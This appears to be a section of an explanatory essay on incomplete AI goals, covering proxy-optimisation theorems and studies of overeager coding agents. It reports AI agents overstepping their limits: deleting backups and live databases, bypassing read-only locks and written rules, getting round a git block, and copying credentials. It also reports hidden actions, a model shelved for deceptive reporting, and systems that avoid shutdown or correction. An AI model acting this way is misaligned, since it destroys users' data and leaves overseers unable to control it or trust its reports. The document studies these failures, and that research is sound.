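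Unwritten customs remain harder for AI agents. *NormGym* (2026) tested whether agents could infer a community's unfamiliar norms while doing simple tasks and found substantial room for improvement. New employees also get local customs wrong, but they usually remember once a colleague corrects them.

Riedl and Desai note that human agents can face fines or criminal penalties, while software can't. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), Kolt, Caputo and colleagues write that AI systems don't currently count as legal actors with duties of their own. They suggest, as a minimum standard, designing AI systems to obey the laws that would apply to a person doing the same job, though someone would have to decide which country's laws to use.

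People also have reasons to be honest besides avoiding punishment. Korinek and Balwit observe that parents, managers and religions try to give people better goals, which is closer to what developers do when they train a model. Training can penalise a model for behaviour that people disapprove of, so it can partly take the place of a conscience, but it penalises only what the graders notice. Values from training can also conflict with a user's wishes. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier shopping experiment in which models that stuck more closely to their training could override those wishes.

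A concern for reputation might be easier to build. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes making an agent's reputation and continued memory depend on how it treats its user over weeks of work. The paper adds that this gives the agent an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can change in response, and that developers would have to measure whether it can.

The law can also put pressure on the company behind an AI system. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about discounted fares. This remedy worked because the passenger found out about the mistake. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that finds the same item at $425 and $450 and buys the more expensive one because its developer has a deal with the seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues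 that developers should owe users a duty of loyalty, which they could breach without harming any user.

Safeguards that work for human workers are less useful for AI agents because agents act faster, and this gap is growing as agents do more work without help. A couple renovating their kitchen can visit every evening and object before the tiles go on. An agent that acts once every ten seconds takes 360 actions in an hour, perhaps before its principal has looked at any of them. The threat of a lawsuit can deter a careful company, but a court that takes a year to decide who should pay can't stop the agent in time.

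Using many copies of one model changes the pattern of mistakes. Suppose 1,000 builders each have a 1% chance of misunderstanding an instruction, and their mistakes are independent. About ten kitchens will go wrong. If 1,000 copies of a model with the same error rate do the work and all interpret the instruction the same way, there is a 99% chance that every kitchen will be fine and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will go wrong. The average is still ten, but total failure is far more likely. Real copies vary more than this because they work in different homes and see different information. A developer can also correct a fault in every copy at once, which isn't possible with human builders.

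Renegotiation is often easier with an AI agent than with a person. The user can usually stop the agent and change her instructions, and unlike the owner of the coal mine, it won't demand more money. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that more strategic systems could be harder to redirect. A system that aims to score well under its present reward has a reason to resist a new one, or to withhold information that would lead people to change the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that making the system uncertain about the true goal might help, because it would then have a reason to value correction.

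Renegotiation also comes too late for irreversible actions, such as publishing customers' payment details. And it requires the principal to know that something is missing. In the basic model Hart describes, both sides can see what the contract left out by the time they renegotiate. A couple will notice if their new kitchen has nowhere to plug in a kettle, but a ministry with an AI-written plan for the whole energy system may not notice what is missing until it has started building.

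## When an omission leads to serious harm

Leaving something out of a goal doesn't always put it at risk. If a ministry's goal doesn't mention birds and the AI system plans to insulate lofts, the plan won't harm the birds. The argument about broad goals therefore depends on its fourth premise, that a strong search for an outcome will affect things the principal did not list. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) quotes a stronger version from Stuart Russell, who wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. A few theorems now establish when this happens and how bad it can get.

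### Sharing 100 units

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. The model represents the world as a list of numbers, one for each thing a person values. She always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so she can't have unlimited amounts of everything. Each thing also has a lowest possible level. She can't describe everything she values, so she gives a machine a proxy, a score that depends on only some of the things on the list. The machine then changes the world step by step, within the limits of what is possible, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

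Suppose a government has 100 units of resources to share among emission cuts, food, wildlife and income. The true value of the result is its utility:

U = ln(emission cuts) + ln(food) + ln(wildlife) + ln(income)

where ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each extra unit of a good worth less than the one before. The government tells an AI system to maximise emission cuts and mentions nothing else.

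| Stage | Emission cuts | Food | Wildlife | Income | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 11.78 |
| Best possible | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 12.88 |
| Later | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11.16 |
| Later still | 97 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.57 |

At first the system does what the government would want. Moving one unit from another good to emission cuts raises utility by about 1/4 and lowers it by only about 1/32. When all the goods are at 25 units, the gain and the loss are equal. When emission cuts reach 70 units, moving another unit adds 1/70 and subtracts 1/10. Utility drops below its starting level once emission cuts pass about 61 units, and it has no lower limit. If the other goods fell to 0.001 units each, utility would be about −16.

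The proxy score rises by one point for every unit the system moves, whether the move helps or hurts, so harmful moves can't be detected from the score alone.

### What the theorem requires

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the system settles in a final state, every good the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible level. If food were still above its minimum, the system could raise its score by giving up a little food for more emission cuts, so it would not yet be in a final state.

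Their main theorem is about how bad this can be. Let s be the state of the world, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that there are enough resources for it. The theorem requires that, for every level of utility u, the set of states with

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact. Roughly, this means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually reach a state that is either unaffordable or worse than u. If the condition holds, maximising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility down to any level one cares to name, provided that an omitted good can fall far enough. If it doesn't hold, at least one incomplete proxy avoids this.

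Diminishing returns are usually enough to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a good's sensitivity as the utility gained from slightly more of it, divided by the extra resources needed. The condition holds if every good's sensitivity falls towards zero as the good becomes more plentiful, as long as the goods contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and the resources needed for more of any good don't fall close to zero. In the climate example, a good's sensitivity is 1 divided by its amount.

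They also simulated a system that recommends posts on a social network, where the designer cares about advertising income, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. They tried every pair of these as the proxy, and each time utility eventually fell below its starting level.

Climate policy fits the theorem's assumptions fairly well, because land, money and skilled workers are limited, and energy crops compete with food and wildlife for land. The fit is worst near the start, because moderate emission cuts also protect harvests and wildlife from warming, so these goods can increase together before they compete. The theorem describes only where the system ends up, not how quickly it gets there, so a government could follow an emissions-only goal for decades and be better off throughout.

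This applies less well to current AI agents, mainly because they control so little. An agent that moves customer records can't redirect a company's whole payroll to database work. But its time and its budget for model use are limited, so if the company scores it only on how many records it moves, it can raise its score by skipping checks that nobody mentioned.

### When the harm disappears

Small changes to the example can make the omission harmless. Neth points out that the theorem guarantees harm only if an omitted good can fall far enough, which may not be possible in practice. For example, if a law sets a minimum for food, wildlife and income, the system might push all three down to that minimum but no further.

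| Minimum for each omitted good | Emission cuts at the end | Utility at the end | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 4.57 | Much worse |
| 10 | 70 | 11.16 | Slightly worse |
| 15 | 55 | 12.13 | Better |
| 20 | 40 | 12.68 | Better |

The break-even minimum is about 13 units. Food reserves, protected forests and minimum incomes are all minimums of this kind, but somebody has to think of a good before a law can protect it. A cap of 55 units on emission cuts would leave 45 for everything else without anyone having to list the other goods. But the system might still take most of what it needs from food, because nothing in its goal favors spreading the losses.

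The harm also disappears if the goods don't compete. If the system could increase emission cuts from 4 to 50 units using resources that nothing else needs, such as sunlight on empty roofs, utility would rise to 14.31. The system would gain nothing by reducing food. It could still damage the harvest by accident, because its objective leaves out food, but a stronger search would not make it look for ways to cause that damage.

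A one-sided goal can be the right one when there are no diminishing returns. Suppose each unit of emission cuts were always worth two points and each unit of anything else one point. Then putting all 100 units into emission cuts would be best, and leaving the other goods out of the goal would do no harm. Few people value food this way, because losing the last of it matters far more than losing part of a surplus.

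A weaker optimiser may stop before it does any harm. In the original example, the government would be best off if the system stopped after moving 21 units into emission cuts, and would be worse off than at the start if the system moved more than 57. The government would have to know roughly where those points were, or notice when the system had passed them.

Neth also objects to the claim that utility can fall without limit. Compactness rules out any utility function with a lowest value, yet there may well be a limit to how bad things can get. If the utilities in the example were compressed into a scale from 0 to 1 without changing their order, the system would make the same choices and the government would still regret them, but the theorem would no longer apply.

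He therefore proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted good is above its minimum today and the world would be worse than it is now if that good fell to its minimum, whatever happened to everything else. In the example, the condition holds if the minimum for food is below 4 units, because no way of sharing the rest would make up for the lost food. The condition is stricter than necessary, because a minimum of 10 units doesn't meet it, yet utility still ends up lower.

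This condition is easier to believe than compactness. Almost everyone would agree that no reduction in emissions makes up for losing nearly all food, and many companies would say that no gain in database speed makes up for losing their customers' privacy. But Neth still assumes that the system can reduce the omitted good to its lowest level.

### Changing the goal along the way

Emission cuts had by far the highest sensitivity at the start of the example, so a goal that mentioned only them was a good choice at first, but keeping that goal caused harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a principal can do better by repeatedly giving the system a new proxy made up of the goods with the highest sensitivity at the time. Utility then keeps rising until the most sensitive goods are too close in sensitivity to choose between, which happens at 25 units each in this example.

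The guarantee holds only if the system changes the world slowly compared with how often the principal reviews it. The system must also be efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted good only when this helps the proxy, and never by more than necessary. An inefficient system could destroy a huge amount of food for a tiny emission cut and still raise its score. In the model, the only safe response to such a system is to switch it off immediately.

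Neth objects that the principal would need to know the sensitivity of everything she cares about, including things she can't measure. If she knew all that, she would hardly need a proxy. He prefers a looser rule, which is to stop when things start getting worse and then look for a better proxy. She would then need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, but even that can be hard to tell. A bad harvest might come from the climate plan or from a drought, and some effects of the plan might not appear for years.

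### Mentioning everything with the wrong weights

Suppose the government mentions all four goods. This may still not be enough, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They study proxies that include every good but trade them off differently from the way people would. In their model, a system with the wrong weights can end up at any point where increasing one good would mean reducing another. In the government's case, every way of using all 100 units is such a point, including the one with 97 units of emission cuts.

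The original example shows how wrong the weights have to be. If the system multiplies the logarithm of emission cuts by some weight and gives the logarithms of the other three goods a weight of one each, it divides the units in proportion to the weights.

| Weight on emission cuts | Emission cuts | Each other good | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 25 | 25 | 12.88 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 12.68 |
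| 5 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 11.71 |
| 97 | 97 | 1 | 4.57 |

Doubling the correct weight does little damage, but at five times that weight, the government is slightly worse off than if it had never used the system. So a rough estimate would help a lot, and the result doesn't mean that an AI system needs exact weights. For climate policy, though, even a rough estimate is hard to agree on, because people differ on how much future generations and other species should count.

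Cross and colleagues also consider researchers who test a system's values before deploying it. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The fourth makes two trains crash, and people rate it 0. The agent has learned the first three ratings exactly but rates the crash 1.

Whether this matters depends on how hard the agent searches. In one of their models of optimisation, the probability of each setting is proportional to e^(k × rating), where k is the agent's optimising power. If all four settings are equally likely at first, the chance of a crash rises from 25% at k = 0 to 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and 99% at k = 50.

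With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and even if only one were rated wrongly, the agent could choose it. Researchers who tested settings at random would almost certainly miss it. The paper proves that if people consider no setting perfect, only a test that rules out every mistake can rule out such an agent. In a continuous world, where states differ by arbitrarily small amounts, every test that allows some error, however little, also allows a dangerous proxy. The proof constructs one by adding a very narrow spike to the true values at the worst state.

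These results show that bad proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one, as Cross and colleagues say. It would be strange for a model to learn a proxy that spikes at exactly the worst outcome. Still, the warning about testing seems right for AI agents. Tests sample ordinary situations, but a strong search looks for the situation with the highest score, and the score may be wrong there.

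### How much a designer would have to say

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund and colleagues calculate a minimum for how much information a designer would have to provide to make a goal safe. They first compare two robots. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. A superintelligent robot with a random goal is dangerous because it is competent. It will rearrange the world to suit that goal, and the result may look nothing like the world people know. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold set somewhere between the values of these two outcomes.

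Their theorem says that a safe reward function must contain at least

(1 / p) × D

bits of information about what the designer wants. D grows with the number of bits it takes to pick out one safe outcome. The other number, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking the outcome for which this chance is highest. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so she needs alternatives. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, she needs about a million of them.

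Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a person might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes. Describing that much would be hopeless, but nobody has measured either number. Suppose a random goal scores about 0.01 on a scale where the safety threshold is 0.5, and p is one in a billion. Then D is about 2.3 bits, and the total is 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes. Developers already train language models on far more text than that, although not all of it concerns what people value.

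The theorem's least plausible assumption is that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Someone who learns that people object to a poisoned river in France can guess that they would object to one in Peru. The paper extends the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that all have the same value, and argues that p could remain tiny because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That may be true of narrow groups. But a capable system could probably find a way to achieve a broad group such as "emissions fall and everyone still has enough to eat" in most circumstances, so p would be close to 1 and the designer would need few alternatives.

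The comparison with present conditions is also a problem for climate policy because, in the model, what people have now is a safe fallback. A company that switches off its coding agent keeps roughly what it had, but warming makes the fallback for climate policy worse every year.

The paper also proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. As long as the fallback options differ in how well they turn out, some reward function and some level of optimisation will do better than the fallback, however little information the designer provides. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself or ending its training early. The theorem doesn't identify the right level of optimisation, and finding it is the hard part in practice.

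"Catastrophe" has a technical meaning in these papers. Cross and colleagues apply their theory to a restaurant whose AI system serves as many meals as possible and gives up entirely on pleasing the customers, which hurts the restaurant but endangers no one else. Sienicki and Sienicki point out more generally that research on specification errors establishes particular ways of failing but doesn't by itself give a probability of human extinction. An argument that such errors would lead to extinction would also have to explain how the harm spreads, why nobody stops it and why people can't recover.

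### Subtasks that become goals

A reward can also go wrong by including something it should have left out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what happens when a system treats a subtask as valuable in itself. In one example, Alice dislikes vegetables but chooses them over ice cream for her health. An assistant that watches her might conclude that she likes the taste. Common methods of learning a reward from people's choices can't distinguish between these two reasons, so they tend to give high rewards to situations that people choose only because they lead to something good.

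The main example has three situations: waiting, preparing and reaching the goal. Suppose the system typically waits for 100 steps before it can prepare. Preparing loses one point, and reaching the goal gains 100, so the full cycle yields 99 points in 102 steps, or 0.97 a step. Suppose also that the learned reward mistakenly gives five points for preparing, and that the system can keep preparing indefinitely.

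| Behaviour | Learned reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the cycle | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Prepare forever | 5 | −1 |

The system prepares forever, which is the worst thing it could do. The paper proves that even a slight confusion of means and ends can cause this if the goal is valuable enough and the system can reach it only rarely. There must also be a preparatory step that the system can easily repeat and that is worth little or nothing on its own.

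In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An AI system that had learned its reward from people climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. The paper describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that has the same problem. A therapist might ask a patient to resist washing her hands for one minute, then for longer. A system that earns a reward for each short success could keep asking for one minute, because a cured patient would leave and the rewards would stop. Similarly, a system that earned rewards for taking steps towards shutdown, but none afterwards, could avoid being shut down so that it kept earning them.

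Large projects often meet the theorem's conditions. A country can reach net zero at most once, but it can commission feasibility studies every month. The HFC-23 credits had a similar flaw, since they paid factories for a step that the factories could keep repeating. Most current AI agents fit the model less well because they do one task and stop, whereas the system in the model collects rewards forever. Agents that run for months would fit the model better.

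### Do AI systems maximise anything?

All these theorems assume a system that pursues a fixed objective as far as it can, and many researchers doubt that trained models do this. According to *Reward is not the optimization target*, a reward shapes a model's habits during training but doesn't usually become the model's goal. A robot rewarded for picking up litter may learn to recognise litter, look for it and put it in a bin without learning to seek the reward by any means available.

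Marklund and colleagues accept part of this objection. Developers usually stop training a model before they release it, and the released model isn't explicitly maximising a reward. It might still behave as if it were, and they leave open when that would happen.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) criticises the assumption that a model trained on an objective will act to optimise it. Training always falls somewhat short of its objective because the data and methods are imperfect. The paper presents this as a problem, since even a perfect description of the goal would not reliably produce a system that pursues it.

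The best experimental evidence for the objection comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same questions and coding tasks at least 30 times each and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's errors can come from bias, which means it gives the same wrong answer every time, as it would if it were consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or from variance, which means its wrong answers differ between attempts. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This was true even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors stayed as inconsistent or became more so, although that trend was noisy.

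Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system steadily pursuing the wrong goal. This is evidence against seeing current models as the relentless optimiser in Russell's climate story. But the models date from 2025, and most of the tests had a known right answer, so many errors probably came from a lack of knowledge. The study measured how scattered the errors were, and a model could make scattered factual errors while consistently ignoring anything its instructions left out. Agents did roughly this in tests that left out constraints. They finished the job as often as usual but broke the unstated rules.

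The people who use a model can also do the optimising themselves, by choosing among its outputs. Suppose one in every 1,000 plans that a model writes exploits a gap in the goal, and such a plan always gets the highest score. A company that asks for a single plan has a 0.1% chance of getting a bad one. A company that asks the same model for 1,000 independent plans and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance.

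## Whether understanding what people mean closes the gap

The last premise of the argument about broad goals is that nothing else reliably supplies what an incomplete instruction leaves out. Language models are the best reason to doubt this. If someone asks any current model whether reducing the human population to zero would be a good way to solve climate change, it will answer no and explain why. If a system can already identify what people would reject, perhaps nobody has to spell it out in the instruction.

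To close the gap, an AI system has to work out what its principal wants and then act on it. Researchers disagree about which step is the hard one and about what language models have changed.

### The argument about literal-minded genies

Much of the disagreement goes back to writing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined someone wishing for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building. The wish comes true when something hurls her out. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine would do what its program specifies, which could be a poor match for what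 people intended.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote with Gillen) argues that GPT-4 should make MIRI more optimistic. He distinguishes between producing a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would and getting an AI system to care about that function. He thinks MIRI used to consider both problems hard, and that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving the first.

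Barnett argues that developers can now access a model's understanding of human values. A system that understood those values might still lie about them or stay silent, and then nobody could use its knowledge. GPT-4 gives its judgements in plain words to anyone who asks, so a developer could ask a model whether an outcome is good and use the answers as the missing function. In the earlier example of a government with 100 units of resources, such a model would give a low score to the plan that leaves one unit of food, even though the government never mentioned food. Barnett doesn't claim that MIRI expected AI systems to be unable to understand people, and he regretted that many readers thought he did.

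Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had missed a step. He said he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He distinguishes what a system can predict from what it prefers, meaning what its actions aim at. In his view, the burning building shows that human wishes have many hidden parts. All of them must be in the system's preferences, and he thinks nobody knows how to reliably put even a simple goal there. He therefore considers progress on prediction weak evidence of progress on this harder problem.

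Soares holds a similar view. Barnett's essay quotes him as saying that most of the problem is pointing a powerful system at anything at all, rather than deciding what to point it at. The essay also quotes an older MIRI research agenda that uses contraception to illustrate the difference. People have learned that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction, but this knowledge doesn't make them object to contraceptives.

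Others on MIRI's side argue that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad preferences. A model with false beliefs about chemistry will make mistakes in chemistry, and probably elsewhere, so almost any test will expose the problem. A model that gives no weight to wildlife can still do excellent chemistry. Critics reply that developers choose what training rewards, so they can penalise a cruel answer as easily as a false one. This is a good reply for faults that graders notice, but helps less with harms nobody has thought of.

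The two sides also disagree about how much it helps to have a judge that anyone can consult. Sceptics point out that a very short program could telephone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this would make a superintelligence safe. But a language model would help more than a stranger, who would not know the details of the plan and could not keep up with thousands of questions. The model's knowledge of what people want is part of the same system that writes the plan.

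Barnett seems right that the literal-minded genie is a poor description of the models people use. A year later, he said that these models usually do what users mean instead of following the words to an extreme. But his standard for a judge, roughly the judgement of an average person, may be too low for a system that searches hard. The railway example from Cross and colleagues showed that a strong search can pick out the one outcome that a judge rates wrongly.

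Yudkowsky's distinction is also sound, but it doesn't show that current models fail to act on what they know. Nobody can yet read a model's preferences directly with much confidence, so the practical test is to give models tasks and see whether they respect unstated limits.

### What a model can guess

Even a model that always acted on its best guess about what the principal wants could not fill every gap in a broad goal. How much it can fill depends on why something is missing.

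Understanding what people mean helps most when the principal knew about a requirement and didn't mention it. A host who asks a robot to wash her wine glasses doesn't have to say that she wants them intact, because nearly everyone does. The robot is less able to infer facts that only she knows. She may be about to throw the glasses out and care only about speed, or one chipped glass may have belonged to her grandmother.

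When a user hasn't decided what she wants, the model can predict what she would probably choose. That may be good enough for choosing a dishwasher programme. But for a large decision, the model would be making the choice for her, and its guess might influence what she later thinks she wanted.

Predicting preferences helps even less when a group has to decide. A model could predict exactly how three ministers rank three ways to cut emissions, and those rankings might still not determine which one the group should choose.

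| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Nuclear power | Wind farms | Carbon tax |
| Environment | Wind farms | Carbon tax | Nuclear power |
| Finance | Carbon tax | Nuclear power | Wind farms |

Two of the three ministers prefer nuclear power to wind farms, two prefer wind farms to a carbon tax, and two prefer a carbon tax to nuclear power. Whichever option the model picks, a majority prefers another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Understanding the ministers better won't solve it, because the model already has their full rankings. Somebody has to choose a voting rule or negotiate a compromise. Barnett's average person doesn't settle the matter either, because an average doesn't show this kind of disagreement.

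A model can be useful even when the person instructing it has never thought of a danger. A host who doesn't know that dishwashers cloud crystal won't think to tell a robot to wash the crystal by hand, but the robot may have learned about the problem from text about washing up. The robot would then be supplying knowledge about the world as well as a guess about what she wants. Similarly, a ministry official who asks for more forests might learn from a model that the wrong trees can dry up a river.

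This works only if the danger appears in what the model has learned or if the model can discover it. A model trained on everything people had written by 1930 would not have read that refrigerator gases could damage the ozone layer. A capable model might discover such a danger through simulations or experiments, but it would need a reason to look. After it reported the danger, people would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and nobody has decided that for something as large as cooling the planet.

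### Deleting the only copy

Most of the evidence on whether AI systems respect unstated limits comes from coding agents, because people already let them work with little supervision and their actions leave detailed records. An agent takes an out-of-scope action when it goes beyond what it was authorised to do during a legitimate task. Some papers call this being overeager.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran about 7,500 trials on 500 scenarios in May 2026. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old-looking backup with the only copy of the login details for the company's live systems. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents deleted the backup, and Anthropic's Claude Code deleted all five files.

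A useful scenario has to distinguish careful agents from careless ones, so the researchers tested each candidate with three scripted ways of doing the task, from cautious to reckless. They kept a scenario only if the reckless script set off traps that the cautious one avoided. They then applied fixed rules to the logs to determine whether a real agent had overstepped.

They also tested what happens when the user doesn't state any limits. They used 76 hand-picked scenarios, each with two versions of the prompt that were identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code can run on models from other companies, and the researchers tried three.

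| Model inside Claude Code | Out-of-scope rate with limits stated | Out-of-scope rate with the statement removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

With GLM-4.6, the agent overstepped in none of the 76 scenarios when the limit was stated and in 13 when it was not. This suggests that agents usually obey stated limits but fail to infer unstated ones in a sizeable minority of cases.

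The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. When the researchers also varied other features, such as the style of the prompt and the number of distracting files, removing the statement raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. MiniMax's rate without the statement was 21.1% in one run and 6.6% in a second. The agents also worked with their permission checks switched off, so users had no chance to stop a risky command. People who reviewed 50 of the runs rejected about a quarter of the violations that the rules had flagged, and all the rejected ones came from one type of scenario.

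How often a model overstepped depended heavily on the software around it. On the full set of 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that tends to check with the user before continuing. This looked like good evidence for building agents that stop and ask.

Later the same month, a team that included some of the same researchers found nearly the opposite ranking. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 trials with four agents and five models, and found overreach in 19.51% of them. OpenHands now had the highest average rate, at 36%, and its rate with Sonnet 4.6 was 42.8%. The lowest rate for any pairing of agent and model was 4.8%, for Google's Gemini CLI running GPT-5.3-Codex.

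The difference comes at least partly from how the second study chose and scored its trials. After each batch, a program estimated which kinds of scenario were leading an agent to overstep and ran more of them, while still running a minimum number of every kind. It also added text or files that encouraged the agent to overstep. The scoring counted files that appeared or disappeared without the user requesting it, including some changes a user might have welcomed. The researchers therefore describe 19.51% as how often they could provoke overreach, which is likely to be higher than the rate in ordinary use.

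Still, some of the behaviour they provoked was serious. When asked only to move an old database to a new design, all four agents copied live passwords into files or logs where other people might find them. A careful agent could have referred to the passwords without writing them out.

Both studies found that the surrounding software affected the results more than the choice of model did. But the reversal for OpenHands means neither study is a good guide to which product is safest.

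### General advice and specific rules

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (October 2026), Do, Nguyen and colleagues looked for 11 kinds of misbehaviour using 7,400 samples based on real software projects. Their highest figure, 98.5%, is the share of tasks in which one agent either failed to read files it needed or read files it didn't need, so it doesn't measure overreach.

Some of their other figures are more relevant to the question. The worst pairing of agent and model made unrequested changes to a function's explanatory note in 59% of code-writing tasks. Another pairing made unnecessary changes to the computer's set-up, such as installing software, in 53% of the tasks that involved running or testing code. Claude Code left behind files that nobody had requested in 79% of those tasks. Many of these extras, such as an additional test script, would only annoy a user. The agents ran on models from 2025,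 including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates are probably out of date.

Do and colleagues found that adding written rules to the prompt did little to reduce misbehaviour. The average rate went from 12.8% to 13.0% for one agent and from 18.2% to 17.0% for another. The rates fell to 6.1% and 12.3% when the researchers gave the agents narrower tools and had a separate model choose the relevant tools and rules for each task. One of these tools, for example, can change a single function but nothing else in the file. The agents sometimes got round the new tools by using the general ones they still had.

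This seems to conflict with the finding in *Overeager Coding Agents* that stating limits helps, probably because the two studies used different kinds of rules. Do and colleagues mostly gave general advice, such as to inspect the relevant files before making changes. The prompts in *Overeager Coding Agents* specified what the agent was allowed to do in that task. An agent can follow a specific limit without working out how it applies, but someone has to think of the limit in advance.

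### Continuing real sessions

Another weakness of artificial scenarios is that capable models increasingly notice when someone is testing them and may behave differently. Lim and Neo tried to avoid this in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (November 2026) by starting from real work. They took 100 recorded sessions in which programmers had used Claude Code and cut each one partway through. A different AI model then played the programmer and supplied the results of the agent's commands, while the model under test continued the work. They tested three models in three situations per session, for a total of 900 audits.

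| Situation | What counted as overstepping | Range across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | Creating, editing or deleting files | 6–31% |
| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | 1–6% |
| The file that the agent needs to change is read-only | Unlocking it or getting round the lock | 87–94% |

The set-up was fairly convincing. An AI judge found the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals, and models showed suspicion that the situation was artificial in only five of the 900 audits.

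A file may be read-only because somebody locked it on purpose or because its settings are wrong, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against editing or unlocking such files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped bypassing the lock. Moonshot's Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 of 100 audits. In one of them, it acknowledged the rule in its reasoning, then wrote "I need to work around it" and tried several ways to do so.

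This comparison separates the two parts of the problem better than the other studies do. Terra and DeepSeek could obey the limit, but they either didn't infer it from the lock or didn't treat the lock as important. Their main difficulty was working out what the user wanted. In some runs, Kimi K3 broke the limit even though it had been given in writing, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's distinction between prediction and preference. But a preference may not be the right explanation. Moonshot has suggested that training on long tasks made the model too likely to keep going.

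An AI system can infer a limit that nobody wrote down and still cross it. In one of Terra's runs, an ordinary attempt to unlock the file failed. Terra found that the file also had a special flag that prevents changes, removed the flag and carried on without telling the user. Lim and Neo think a person reading the log would see a routine repair, although Terra had correctly identified what the flag was for.

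About seven in ten audits scored 1, meaning no concern, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the three models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5. The figure for using a colleague's login may be too low because some agents never came across the login. The model that played the programmer also judged the audits, and it belongs to the same family as one of the three models it judged. A human reviewer checked 30 audits and agreed with nearly all the verdicts about logins and locks, but disagreed more often about what counts as overstepping when a user only asks questions.

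### Incidents and a cancelled release

Developers have seen similar behaviour when monitoring their own staff's use of new models. According to Lim and Neo, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had got round a block on git, a program for managing code, by giving the command another name. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had copied access tokens to another computer to restart a stalled job. The user had only asked it to keep the job running. Both models were pursuing something the user wanted, but by means the user had not approved.

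Agents have also destroyed data outside the companies that develop the models. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to the incident report that *SNARE* cites. The customer, investor Jason Lemkin, later restored the data. A better guess about his wishes would not have prevented the deletion, because he had already told the agent about the freeze.

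More capable models don't necessarily keep to their limits better. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's safety standards (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But according to OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, it did worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within the authorised scope and whether it reported its actions properly (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The reporting test matters because someone who delegates a long task often has little evidence of what happened except the agent's report.

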